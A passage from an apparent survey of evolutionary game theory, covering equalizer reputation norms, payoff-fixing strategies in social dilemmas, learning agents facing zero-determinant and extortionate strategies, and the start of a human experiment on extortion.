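Glynatsi and colleagues illustrate their result with Generous Scoring and a second norm, Cautious Scoring, at b = 1, c = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. The required difference is 0.1/0.98, or about 0.102. Under Generous Scoring the intended chance of a good reputation is 1 after cooperation and 0.898 after defection, whoever the recipient is. Cautious Scoring has the same two values for donors who meet a good recipient. Those who meet a bad one get 0.102 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. (The paper's figure caption calls both norms first-order, but Cautious Scoring depends on the recipient's reputation and is therefore second-order.)

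Once assessment errors are included, the chances of a good reputation are round numbers:

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous Scoring | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Cautious Scoring | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Let h be the fraction of residents with a good reputation. Residents help good recipients and refuse bad ones, so under Generous Scoring h settles where

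h = 0.99h + 0.89(1 − h)

which gives h ≈ 0.989. Counting one turn as donor and one as recipient, a resident earns (b − c)h = 0.9 × 0.989 = 0.89. Under Cautious Scoring the equation is h = 0.99h + 0.01(1 − h), so h = 0.5 and a resident earns 0.45.

Mutants should earn the same, and they do:

| Mutant | Good reputation under Generous Scoring | Payoff | Good reputation under Cautious Scoring | Payoff |
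|---|---|---|---|---|
| always cooperates | 0.99 | 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 |
| always defects | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| helps only bad recipients | 0.891 | 0.891 − 0.001 = 0.89 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 |

Under Cautious Scoring, half of the first mutant's recipients are good and half are bad, so the mutant's chance of a good reputation is the average of 0.99 and 0.11.

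The general proof takes one line. Suppose a mutant cooperates in a fraction x of its turns as donor, and let d be the chance that a player who always defects gets a good reputation. Each act of cooperation adds c/b to that chance, so the mutant earns

b(d + (c/b)x) − cx = bd

and x drops out. The imposed payoff is what an unconditional defector gets, just as it was for an equalizer in the repeated game. The timing of the mutant's cooperation doesn't matter either, since every single decision breaks even.

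### Choosing the payoff

An assessor can change the payoff by changing d, as long as the two approval probabilities still differ by c/b. For example, suppose b = 1, c = 0.1 and the rule ignores the recipient. If d is 0.5, the assessor approves of half of all defections and 60 percent of cooperative acts, and every mutant earns 0.5. Errors keep each approval probability between μ and 1 − μ, so d can range from 0.01 to 0.89 in this example. With b = 3, c = 1 and no errors, the imposed payoff can be anything from 0 to 2, the same range available to an enforcer in the repeated game.

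But residents also earn bd under the same rule, so an assessor who limits a mutant's payoff to 0.45 instead of 0.89 also halves everyone else's. Under Cautious Scoring, residents refuse half of all recipients.

Glynatsi and colleagues assume one assessment rule for everybody, but a platform that can identify its users could get around this problem by judging the target by an equalizer rule and everyone else by Stern Judging. The residents would still discriminate, so a good reputation would still be worth b to the target, and the calculation above would apply unchanged. The platform could then hold the target to any payoff between 0.01 and 0.89 while the rest of the population kept earning about 0.89. This is much more power than a single rule provides, and users might reasonably object to it.

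### Who delivers the payoff

The assessor relies on the residents to act on its judgements, but under a common equalizer rule they have no reason to keep doing so because, like the mutant, they get the same payoff whatever they do.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, the assessor approves of two thirds of defections, and one resident in ten stops discriminating and always defects. A good reputation now attracts help only from the other nine tenths, so Δv falls from 3 to 2.7. Cooperating still adds 1/3 to the chance of a good reputation, but this is now worth only 0.9, less than the cost of 1. The defectors earn 1.80 each and the discriminators about 1.70. A resident who switches to helping everyone lowers Δv by the same amount, because that help doesn't depend on reputation either. Once enough residents have switched to always defecting or always helping, defection is strictly better for everybody.

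An assessor who notices the change can restore indifference by raising the difference between the judgements from 0.33 to 0.37. This works as long as at least a third of the residents still discriminate. Below that, a good reputation is worth less than 1, and even rewarding every act of cooperation and no defections wouldn't make cooperating worthwhile.

Residents enforce a stable norm out of self-interest, so it doesn't depend on this goodwill. Under Stern Judging with b = 1, c = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, a donor who helps a good recipient ends up 0.88 better off than one who refuses, and a donor who refuses a bad recipient ends up 1.08 better off than one who helps. Residents earn 0.891 each, while an unconditional cooperator earns 0.880 and an unconditional defector earns 0.020. Generous Scoring also produces nearly full cooperation among residents and almost exactly the same payoff for them,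 but a defector there earns as much as they do.

An assessor cannot turn an equalizer into a steering rule by raising the reward for cooperation slightly above c/b in every case. Helping bad recipients would then also increase a player's payoff, as under Image Scoring, and once residents help everyone, a good reputation brings no advantage. The leading eight avoid this problem by making it advantageous to cooperate with good recipients and defect against bad ones.

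### Costs and errors the assessor misjudges

To set the difference at c/b, the assessor needs to know both numbers, and c has to be the mutant's own cost. Suppose the assessor has set up Generous Scoring for a cost of 0.1, but cooperating actually costs one mutant 0.2. Each act of cooperation still returns 0.1 in expected help, so the mutant earns

0.89 − 0.1x

where x is again the fraction of its turns as donor in which it cooperates. Always defecting gives 0.89 and always cooperating gives 0.79, so the payoff is no longer fixed and the mutant has a strict reason to defect. A mutant whose cost is 0.05 has the opposite incentive, with 0.94 for always cooperating and 0.89 for always defecting. No common first-order rule can make both of them indifferent. The assessor would need a separate rule for each player, and would have to know each player's cost.

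Stern Judging tolerates such mistakes much better. With the same b and μ, a donor still does best by helping good recipients at any cost below 0.98.

A wrong estimate of the error rate does less damage here. If assessors err 5 percent of the time instead of the assumed 1 percent, cooperating once returns about 0.092 in expected help and costs 0.1, so a constant defector earns roughly 0.008 more than a constant cooperator. Disguise is a bigger problem because the mutant controls it. Murase argues that defectors have a natural incentive to pass off their defections as cooperation. If a fifth of a constant defector's refusals pass as help, its payoff under Generous Scoring rises from 0.89 to 0.91, and perfect disguise would raise it to 0.99.

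Murase examines letting donors sacrifice some of their own payoff to punish recipients with bad reputations, as a way to keep cooperation stable. If punishment takes β from the recipient, a good reputation is worth b + β instead of b. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and observers detect only a quarter of defections. The reputational loss from defecting is then 0.75, too little to deter it. With β = 3 the loss is 1.5, and cooperation becomes stable again, provided punishing reduces the donor's payoff by less than 6 and assessment errors are rare.

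Schmid and colleagues are more optimistic about how much anyone has to know. In their simulations, players who copied successful neighbours and occasionally tried something new often arrived at rules that always reward cooperation and sometimes forgive defection, without calculating anything. But these players were choosing their own rules, so the result doesn't show what number an outside assessor should set. Cooperation based on reputation also declined quickly once there was more than about one mutation per generation.

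The result depends on other assumptions too. The payoff is fixed for one rare mutant, but a large group of deviators would change the value of a good reputation for everyone, as the example of one resident in ten showed. Reputations have only two grades. Glynatsi and colleagues say that more grades would make the analysis much more complex, so it is unclear how an assessor should set up an equalizer with, for example, five-star ratings. Their theorem also requires everyone to agree on who is good. In the simulations of *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, where opinions can differ, most of the leading eight fail to evolve.

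### New identities

A bad reputation does no harm to a player who can drop it. In the cooperative equilibria of Schmid and colleagues, players treat strangers as good until they learn otherwise. If players can also change their names for free, a defector can take a new name after every bad judgement and always look good. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, it then earns 1 in every pair of turns, instead of the 0.89 that Generous Scoring is meant to impose or the 0.45 of Cautious Scoring. A constant cooperator who uses the same trick earns 0.9, so defection is again strictly better, by the full cost of cooperating.

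Charging for new names helps only if the charge is high enough. Replacing a bad reputation with a good one is worth Δv, which is b here. A defector still gains by buying a new name after each bad judgement if the price is below 1. It would need a new name after about 11 percent of its turns as donor under Generous Scoring and after 55 percent under Cautious Scoring.

The alternative is to start every newcomer as bad, so that someone with a bad reputation gains nothing by taking a new name. This also hurts honest newcomers, who each miss the one act of help that a good reputation is worth. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this trade-off in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, players have finite lives, make occasional mistakes and can change names freely. Cooperation survives if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players, and Friedman and Resnick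 prove that no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation. They also discuss entry fees, which would let players trust newcomers but would keep out some who expect to earn little. They also propose a free pseudonym that each person can obtain only once, so that a platform could hold people to their record without learning who they are.

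## Fixed payoffs in other social dilemmas and with private opinions

The equalizer norms of Glynatsi and colleagues require a donation game and a public reputation for each player. Hübner and colleagues drop both requirements. They prove that if the game is likely enough to continue and errors are rare enough, a population can fix a lone deviator's payoff in every two-player social dilemma, even if all players keep their opinions of each other private. Their definition of a social dilemma covers the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the hawk-dove game.

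### A model without shared ratings

In each round, two randomly chosen players out of n each decide whether to cooperate, and everyone else watches. Each onlooker misperceives each action with probability ε, independently of the other onlookers, so two onlookers can form different opinions of the same interaction. Hübner (2025) specifies in *Reciprocity and inequality in social dilemmas*, the thesis with the full proofs, that the two players always see each other's actions correctly.

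The parameter λ is the probability that an onlooker updates an opinion after watching others play. Players rely entirely on direct experience if λ = 0, and respond to a co-player's most recent interaction, whoever it was with, if λ = 1.

### How likely players must be to meet again

As before, δ is the probability that two players who have just met will meet again. In the donation game, an equalizer exists if δ is at least

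δ₀ = c/b with direct experience (λ = 0), or

δ₁ = c / [b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)] with reputation (λ = 1).

With b = 3, c = 1, ten players and no errors, these thresholds are 1/3 and 1/19, which correspond to games that last an average of 23.5 and 3.5 rounds across the whole population.

Both numbers come from the condition for Tit-for-Tat, which requires at least a 1/3 chance that somebody will get to reciprocate. With direct experience, only the same partner can reciprocate, but with reputation any next partner can. When δ is 1/19, a player's chance of playing again with anybody is exactly 1/3.

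Errors affect only responses based on reputation. A third party's response is worth at most (1 − 2ε)b to the player it watched, and at ε = 1/3 this equals the cost of cooperating, 1. The two thresholds are then equal for any population size. Above that error rate, direct experience works better, and with ten players no equalizer with λ = 1 exists once ε exceeds 3/8.

For other dilemmas, the threshold without errors is

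δ_λ = 1 / (1 + [1 + (n − 2)λ] × G)

where G = (min{T, R} − max{P, S}) / max{|T − R|, |P − S|}. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, G is 2/2 = 1. The table compares this game with the donation game and with the other two games that Hübner and colleagues simulated, again for ten players:

| Game | T, R, P, S | Threshold with direct experience | Threshold with reputation | Highest payoff an equalizer can impose |
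|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 3, 2, 0, −1 | 1/3 | 1/19 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 3 |
| Hawk-dove | 4, 2, −2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 2 |

This prisoner's dilemma has higher thresholds than the donation game because defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, as much as mutual cooperation gains over mutual defection. In the donation game, it gains only half as much. Errors also do more harm here, since with ten players reputation loses its advantage at an error rate of about 23 percent, compared with 33 percent in the donation game.

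### Why the last action is not enough

Generous Tit-for-Tat and Generous Scoring are reactive strategies: they respond only to the co-player's last action. Such strategies suffice in the donation game, where Hübner and colleagues show that remembering more doesn't lower the thresholds. In games where R + P ≠ S + T, however, if there are more than two players and any errors, the only reactive strategies using third-party information that are Nash equilibria are unconditional ones, such as always defecting.

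This is because payoffs now depend on whether the two players' actions match. Suppose a deviator and its partners each cooperate half the time. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the deviator averages 1 whether the two always make the same move or always make opposite moves. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it averages 2 if their moves always match and 2.5 if they never do. Reactive residents can cancel out the effect of how often the deviator cooperates, but not this matching effect, because they ignore what the deviator's partner did.

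To prove that this can always be exploited, Hübner and colleagues build a deviator with a longer memory. They take two histories that differ only in whether the deviator cooperated or defected in one early meeting with a particular resident. That action affects how the resident is likely to behave at their next meeting. The deviator plays exactly like the residents until one of these histories occurs. When it next meets that resident, it is slightly more likely than usual to cooperate after one history and slightly less likely after the other. This changes how often the two players' actions match.

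Hübner shows that the deviator does not lose later what it gains in that meeting, because more matching with one resident raises the deviator's total matching over the whole game, while everybody's overall rates of cooperation stay the same. Depending on the payoffs, the deviator profits from either more matching or less, so at least one version of this strategy always beats the residents' own. The proof uses errors only to ensure that enough different histories can occur. Hübner expects later work to extend the result to more cases.

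The theorem excludes an exact equilibrium, but the deviator's gain may be small. If reactive residents cancel the effect of the deviator's cooperation rate, its payoff can vary by at most half the gap between R + P and S + T. That is half a point in this prisoner's dilemma and close to zero in a game that is almost a donation game. An outside party that needs only a roughly constant payoff could still use a simple rule in such a game.

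### Why the last interaction is enough

The solution is to remember both actions in the co-player's last interaction. The recipe for an equalizer in the two-player game also works here, with one change: the starting point is now the action of whoever the co-player last met. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a target of 3 and an adjustment of 1/3 per point, it gives:

| Co-player's last interaction | Co-player earned | Shortfall from 3 | Starting point | Probability of cooperating now |
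|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| co-player defected, its partner cooperated | 5 | −2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| co-player cooperated, its partner defected | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| both defected | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

These are the same four probabilities that a single enforcer would use against one opponent. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points and lowers the next partner's probability of cooperating by 2/3. Defecting against a defector gains 1 point and lowers that probability by 1/3. A reactive strategy has to treat these two defections alike.

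If λ = 1 and there are no errors, the sum cancels as it does in the two-player game, because each partner starts from what the previous partner did. The deviator's expected total over n games therefore stays within 3 points of 3n, for any n. For other values of λ, and for games that may end, Hübner uses a version of Akin's lemma, which links the residents' four probabilities to the long-run frequencies of the outcomes the deviator faces.

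Private opinions cause fewer problems here than under norms such as Stern Judging, where one mistaken opinion leads to others. An equalizer player looks only at the two actions in an interaction, which it may misperceive, and ignores earlier opinions of the people involved. The deviator's expected payoff depends on how its partners respond on average, not on whether they agree with one another.

Residents can correct for a known error rate by making their responses more extreme, but this lowers the highest payoff they can impose. With ten players, λ = 1, an endless game and 10 percent errors, that payoff falls from 3 to about 2.79. The best available equalizer then forgives only 12 percent of defections against a cooperator, compared with 33 percent without errors.

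### Simulations and the stag hunt

No formula is known for the players' payoffs in these larger games, so Hübner and colleagues checked their results by simulation. They placed one mutant among 49 residents who used an equalizer, with λ = 0.5, δ = 0.99 and an error rate of 0.1 percent. For each of three games, they drew 100 random mutant strategies and simulated each one 500,000 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, the residents' four probabilities were 1, 0.331, 1 and 0.666, almost the same as in the table above. All the mutants earned the same average payoff, but their resident opponents' payoffs varied with the mutant's strategy.

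In the prisoner's dilemma and the hawk-dove game, the residents imposed the payoff from mutual cooperation. They can't do this in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation yields 3 but a player who always defects gets at most 2, even if every partner cooperates. The residents could therefore impose a payoff of only about 2.

The stag hunt doesn't need an equalizer, because cooperation is already the best reply to cooperation. A population that used the equalizer would lose a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation to make its members indifferent.

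Residents can also fix a deviator's payoff without memory in the stag hunt and the hawk-dove game. If all residents cooperate with probability 1/2, a deviator gets an average of 1.5 per game in this stag hunt and 1 in this hawk-dove game, whatever it does. The prisoner's dilemma has no such strategy, because defecting always earns a higher payoff against a partner who ignores the past.

### Every partner has to take part

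The result requires all n − 1 other players to use the equalizer, a much stronger condition than in the two-player game, where one enforcer is enough. Suppose the residents use the four probabilities from the table, with λ = 1 and no errors, but one in ten of the deviator's partners always defects. A deviator who always cooperates then earns 2.70 per game, and one who always defects earns about 2.85. If those partners always cooperate instead, the payoffs are 3.00 and 3.15. In both cases, the deviator earns more by defecting.

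An outside party that controls only one participant therefore can't use this method to fix someone's total payoff. With direct experience alone, that participant could at least fix what the target earns when the two meet, but in a large population those meetings contribute only a small part of the total. A company that supplied the software for all the other players would be better able to fix the total.

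Independent residents have no more reason to keep using the equalizer than they do under an equalizer norm, so the equilibrium is not evolutionarily stable. Hübner and colleagues point out that no strategy is evolutionarily stable in endless games without errors, because some mutant can always spread by neutral drift.

### Cooperation through indifference in economics

Economists had already used indifference to sustain cooperation when players see different things. In a standard example, firms have agreed to keep prices high but can't observe each other's prices or sales. To decide whether to punish a rival, a firm would have to work out what the rival has seen, what the rival thinks the firm has seen, and so on.

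*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) describes a way around this that Piccione and, separately, Ely and Välimäki had found for the prisoner's dilemma in 2002. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy remains optimal whatever the other player has observed, so neither has to guess what the other saw. Players achieve this by keeping each other indifferent between certain actions. Equalizers go further by making every strategy equally good for the other player, whereas a belief-free equilibrium can leave some actions strictly worse.

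In the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria can support essentially any payoffs that give both players at least what they could secure alone, if the players are patient and observe each other accurately. Ely and colleagues found that in most other games these equilibria support only some of those payoffs. Hübner and colleagues' result is consistent with this because it is narrower. They show that full cooperation is possible in every two-player social dilemma, and in the stag hunt they rely on unconditional cooperation to achieve it.

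*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) extended the approach to large communities, where players meet a new partner in every period and see only that partner's past actions. In the paper's equilibrium, players ignore their own past and are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

The lecture slides *Micro Theory Reading Group* (Celiktemur, 2011) set out the construction. Every record has a target payoff, which determines how likely the next partner is to cooperate. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and future payoffs count for 80 percent of the total, a player with a target of 3 that defects against a cooperator earns 5 now, and its target drops to 2.5. Defecting brings no gain, because 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3. The next partner then cooperates with probability 0.75.

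The discount factor must be at least 1/2 for these payoffs and 1/3 for the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Everyone plays in every period, so this factor corresponds to the chance of playing again with any partner. Measured that way, the reputation thresholds of Hübner and colleagues are also 1/2 and 1/3.

Both models divide prisoner's dilemmas by the same condition, R + P = S + T. Celiktemur reports that a record of only the last action is enough for Takahashi's equilibrium when this condition holds, written there as T − R = P − S. In any other prisoner's dilemma, no record of limited length is enough. Hübner and colleagues avoid the long record by also recording what the co-player's partner did. To fix payoffs outside the donation game, a rating platform can thus keep either a complete list of each user's own actions or just the latest interaction with both sides' actions.

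If players see only their partners' past actions and T − R is at least as large as P − S, the only equilibrium in which everyone strictly prefers to follow the rules is permanent defection. Both prisoner's dilemmas used here meet that payoff condition. Cooperation is then possible only if players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which makes it fragile. If a small part of the population deviates by mistake for a while, cooperation in Takahashi's equilibrium stays at its new level in the donation game, but gradually dies out with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. It recovers only if T − R is smaller than P − S.

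Another weakness is that looking up a partner's record must be free. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result fails if looking up the record costs even a tiny amount. A player who is indifferent between cooperating and defecting has no reason to pay for information about which to choose. The same objection applies to the residents in Hübner and colleagues' model, who have to keep watching other people's games.

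## Learning agents facing a fixed payoff-controlling strategy

An agent that learns from its payoffs moves towards behaviour that has earned higher payoffs. Against an equalizer, all behaviour earns the same payoff in the long run, so the agent's behaviour may change, but not in any particular direction. An enforcer who wants a certain behaviour needs a different strategy, and whether that strategy works depends on how the agent learns.

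### A payoff with no slope

In the donation game with reputations, let d now stand for the amount by which an act of cooperation raises the donor's chance of a good reputation. If the residents are discriminators, a good reputation is worth b, so each act of cooperation is worth

db − c

to the donor. With b = 3 and c = 1 this is zero at d = 1/3, the equalizer's value. At d = 0.5 each act gains the donor 0.5, and at d = 0.2 each act loses 0.4. As with a subsidy, steering requires this value to differ from zero, and a fixed payoff requires it to be zero. The same formula covers an enforcer in the repeated game who responds only to the opponent's last move, with d as the difference between the enforcer's two probabilities of cooperating.

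When cooperating and defecting earn the same payoff, a learner's policy can drift. Suppose a policy-gradient learner cooperates with probability 1/2 and earns 2 whatever it does. A basic version of the method raises the log-odds of the action just taken by the learning rate times the payoff times the probability of the other action. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of cooperating rises to 0.525 if the learner cooperates and falls to 0.475 if it defects. These changes average out to zero, but each one still moves the policy. The steps shrink near 0 and 1, so the policy can stay near one end for a long time. Many implementations subtract the average past payoff first, which removes the drift in this example. But real payoffs vary from round to round, and that variation keeps the policy moving.

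The slope also depends on how the learner values the future. Against Generous Tit-for-Tat, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by an average of 1 in the next round. A learner that weights the next round at 90 percent therefore values cooperating at a net loss of 0.1 and gradually learns to defect, even though its average payoff stays at 2. To remove this incentive, the enforcer would have to raise d from 0.33 to 0.37. An enforcer can therefore fix a learner's average payoff without knowing anything about the learner, but it needs the learner's discount factor to make the learner indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

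For players who remember one round, Mirani and McAvoy prove that if the payoff gradient is zero at even one policy whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, then the enforcer is using an equalizer and the gradient is zero everywhere. The one exception is an enforcer who repeats its own first move forever. Against any other strategy, a gradient learner keeps moving until at least one of its probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

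An enforcer can also fix the opponent's payoff approximately, by keeping it within a range. *Payoff Control in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hao, Li and Zhou, 2018) shows how to choose the upper and lower limits. In the running example, one of its strategies keeps every opponent's payoff between 0.5 and 1.5, so an opponent can gain at most 1 point per round by learning. When the two limits are equal, the strategy is an equalizer.

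### When the residents learn too

Residents who learn can undo a rule that rewards cooperation with everyone, because they stop withholding help from players with a bad reputation. Suppose the assessor sets d at 0.4, whoever the recipient is. Cooperation is at first worth 0.2. Once residents help a fraction y of bad recipients, a good reputation is worth only 3(1 − y), and an act of cooperation is worth

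0.4 × 3(1 − y) − 1

which reaches zero at y = 1/6. The residents' own learning has turned the steering rule back into an equalizer.

This balance is fragile. If residents happen to help a few more bad recipients, cooperating lowers their payoff and they start to help less. A good reputation regains its value if they mainly refuse bad recipients, but if they cut their help to good recipients just as fast, they keep helping less until everyone defects.

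The first part of this argument comes from Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein, who used it against Image Scoring in 2001, according to lecture slides from ICTS (2025), a research centre in Bengaluru. The slides also show a simulation in which players have scores from −5 to 5, and each player helps anyone whose score reaches that player's own threshold. Offspring copy their parent's threshold, except for one in a thousand, which gets a random threshold. Cooperation and defection kept alternating. Populations of discriminators drifted towards helping almost everyone, defectors invaded, and strict discriminators eventually replaced the defectors.

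Something similar happens in the repeated game when everyone adapts. Chen and colleagues studied populations of zero-determinant players, and their formula implies that the stable equalizers are those that impose a payoff below (R + S + T)/3, which is 4/3 in the running example. A population near an equalizer that imposes 1 returns to the equalizers after a small disturbance, but one near Generous Tit-for-Tat, which imposes 2, moves further away. The equalizers also form one border of a region in which selection raises all four probabilities of cooperating.

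### Strategies that make both payoffs rise together

The extortionate and generous strategies from the earlier example, with χ = 3, both have d = 0.6. Each act of cooperation is therefore worth 0.8 to the opponent, and the enforcer gains from it too. Press and Dyson conjectured from simulations that a self-interested learner facing an extortioner always has a path to the highest possible payoff. However, the learner may take a different path, so the existence of this one is of limited use to the enforcer.

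Jing Chen and Aleksey Zinger closed this gap in 2014. Mirani and McAvoy describe Chen and Zinger's central idea, the adapting path, as a smooth change of policy that keeps raising the learner's payoff until no small change can improve it. Chen and Zinger proved that against any zero-determinant strategy with a positive χ, every adapting path ends at the learner's maximum possible payoff. The enforcer then also gets its maximum, since the two payoffs rise together.

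The theorem requires

2P < S + T < 2R

The condition S + T < 2R is part of the usual definition of the prisoner's dilemma. The condition 2P < S + T requires that two players who take turns exploiting each other do better than two who always defect. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 meets both, since 2P = 0, S + T = 2 and 2R = 4.

This guarantee is strong because the enforcer only needs to know that the learner keeps adapting to raise its own payoff, not what rule it follows. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) extends it to players who discount later payoffs, provided they don't discount them too heavily. The learner doesn't always end up cooperating unconditionally, because if the enforcer always cooperates after mutual cooperation, the learner only needs to do the same.

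Many learning programs don't climb steadily, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Hao and colleagues simulated one such program, which keeps a running estimate of how valuable each action is after each outcome. Against a strategy that favoured the enforcer but made mutual cooperation the learner's best result, the enforcer stayed ahead for a long time before both players settled on mutual cooperation. Against another strategy, designed to give each player a payoff of 1, both ended up with 1. Only four such games are reported, so the results are more illustrations than tests.

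### Learners that stop too early

Mirani and McAvoy show that the guarantee can fail when the payoff condition doesn't hold. Their learner starts from a random policy and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which its payoff rises fastest. For each of three games, they tried 100 zero-determinant strategies with a positive χ and ran 100 learners against each:

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Condition that fails | Strategies against which learners reached different payoffs | Learners who stopped short against those strategies |
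|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 0, −1 | S + T < 2R | 71 of 100 | about 8% |
| 9, 3, 0, −1 | S + T < 2R | 78 of 100 | about 15% |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2P < S + T | 100 of 100 | about 15% |

In the first two games, taking turns gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, so they are not strict prisoner's dilemmas. The third game is a strict prisoner's dilemma, and some learners always ended up in mutual defection in that game. Most learners still reached the best payoff in all three games.

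Dropping the zero-determinant requirement causes worse failures, even in the ordinary game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. One strategy that Mirani and McAvoy tested cooperates with probability 0.997 after mutual cooperation but at most 0.018 after any other outcome. An opponent who always cooperates earns 2.57 per round and one who always defects earns 1.06, yet about 61 percent of learners ended up defecting.

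A constant cooperator that starts from the enforcer's defection waits about 56 rounds on average for the enforcer to cooperate, and earns nothing in the meantime. Mutual cooperation then lasts about 333 rounds. A learner that mostly defects gets none of this benefit from cooperating slightly more often, because its next defection almost certainly ends any mutual cooperation. Each attempt to cooperate lowers its payoff, so it learns to cooperate less often.

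The enforcer can lose much more than the learner. Against another strategy, learners stopped at nearly equal payoffs of 1.81, 1.85 or 1.87, but the enforcer's corresponding payoffs were 0.80, 3.77 and 2.83. The first outcome, the worst for both, was the most common. Such strategies were a minority of the 1,000 that Mirani and McAvoy sampled. Still, an outside party that uses anything other than a zero-determinant strategy should test it against learners with many different starting policies.

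Randomness in the search helps somewhat. Mirani and McAvoy also tried a learner that samples a nearby policy and keeps it if it earns more. They widened the sampling range a total of 900 times across 100 of the difficult strategies, and the learner's average payoff rose in 49 percent of cases and fell in 16 percent. They found it more promising to let the learner make occasional mistakes in carrying out its policy.

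### Opponents that don't give in

So far the enforcer has kept its strategy fixed while the other player learned. If the extortioner learns instead, it may be better off giving up extortion. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call an opponent's strategy unbending if it has this effect. Formally, the extortioner's payoff against an unbending strategy must fall as χ rises, and no other parameter of the extortioner's strategy may affect either player's payoff.

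Generous strategies are unbending. Suppose the extortioner and the generous player from the earlier example meet, with χ = 3. The extortioner earns 1.5 per round and the generous player 0.5. If the extortioner lowers χ to 1, which makes it a Tit-for-Tat player, both earn 2. The generous player would have earned 0.8 by giving in completely, so by holding out it earns 0.3 less per round until the extortioner changes its strategy, which may never happen.

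Pavlov is also unbending in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu examine a wider set of learners in the donation game, those who respond only to the other player's last move. For one large class of unbending strategies, they prove that a learner earns the most either by always cooperating after the other player cooperates or by never cooperating. If the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is at least the golden ratio, about 1.62, the first option is best against every strategy in the class.

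A learner can fail to reach full cooperation even when it would earn more by cooperating than by always defecting. In one of Chen and Fu's examples, with b = 3 and c = 1, the fixed strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation, cooperates with probability 2/3 after only the learner defected and 1/4 after both defected, and never cooperates after only the learner cooperated. A learner that always reciprocates cooperation earns 2 against this strategy, while one that always defects earns about 1.29. But if the learner never cooperates after the strategy defects, raising its probability of cooperating after the strategy cooperates lowers its payoff until that probability reaches 0.2, and raises it after that. Under their payoff formula, constant defection is a local maximum here, so a gradient learner that starts close enough to it will stay there.

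Unbending players can also protect others. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studies a structured population of unconditional cooperators, extortioners, and a third type whose strategy came from a machine-learning search and turned out to be unbending. These unbending players made cooperation much more resilient, and their long-run share of the population hardly changed as the extortioners demanded more.

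### Agents that anticipate learning

An enforcer can find an extortionate strategy without knowing the algebra of zero-determinant strategies. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents to take into account that their partners are learning. A naive agent in their experiments responds only to the current game and updates its policy after each batch of games. A learning-aware agent remembers a long series of games, during which its naive partner updates many times, and maximises its total payoff over the series. It can therefore accept a lower payoff early on if this changes the partner's later behaviour.

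It is hard to tell how much a single action contributed to such changes. A naive learner usually updates from many games played in parallel, so one action has only a small effect on the update, but the update then affects all of those games. The training method of Meulemans and colleagues adds up these small effects by crediting each action with the later payoffs from all the parallel games. When they trained the same neural network with an earlier method that gives too much weight to the current game, whole groups ended up defecting.

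In the repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started as constant defectors. Their policies resembled the extortionate strategies of Press and Dyson. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became cooperative, because an extortionate policy rewards its partner for cooperating more.

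Groups that contained both naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. A learning-aware agent updates its policy only after the whole series, so its partners can't observe it learning during the series. They therefore have no evidence that changing their own behaviour could lead the others out of defection.

Meulemans and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain an older method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and co-workers introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its partner's policy would change over the next learning steps and includes this change in its own gradient. Two LOLA agents learn to cooperate if they look a few steps ahead, but if they look many steps ahead, they try to extort each other and both earn little. Meulemans and colleagues found that a policy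 trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and then kept fixed extorted a new naive learner.

Extortion doesn't always leave the learner worse off than the alternatives. In another game from the same research, two players pick apples and can temporarily freeze each other. The apples grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a polluted river. Learning-aware agents got their naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze the agents less often. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the older methods, because there were more apples.

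### Experiments with people

People learn from payoffs too, but they may also care about fairness. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year biology students at two German universities each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

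| Program | χ | Cooperates after: both cooperated / only the program did / only the student did / neither did | Students | Program's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 3 | 0.692 / 0 / 0.538 / 0 | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 1.5 | 0.857 / 0 / 0.786 / 0 | 14 | €0.208 |
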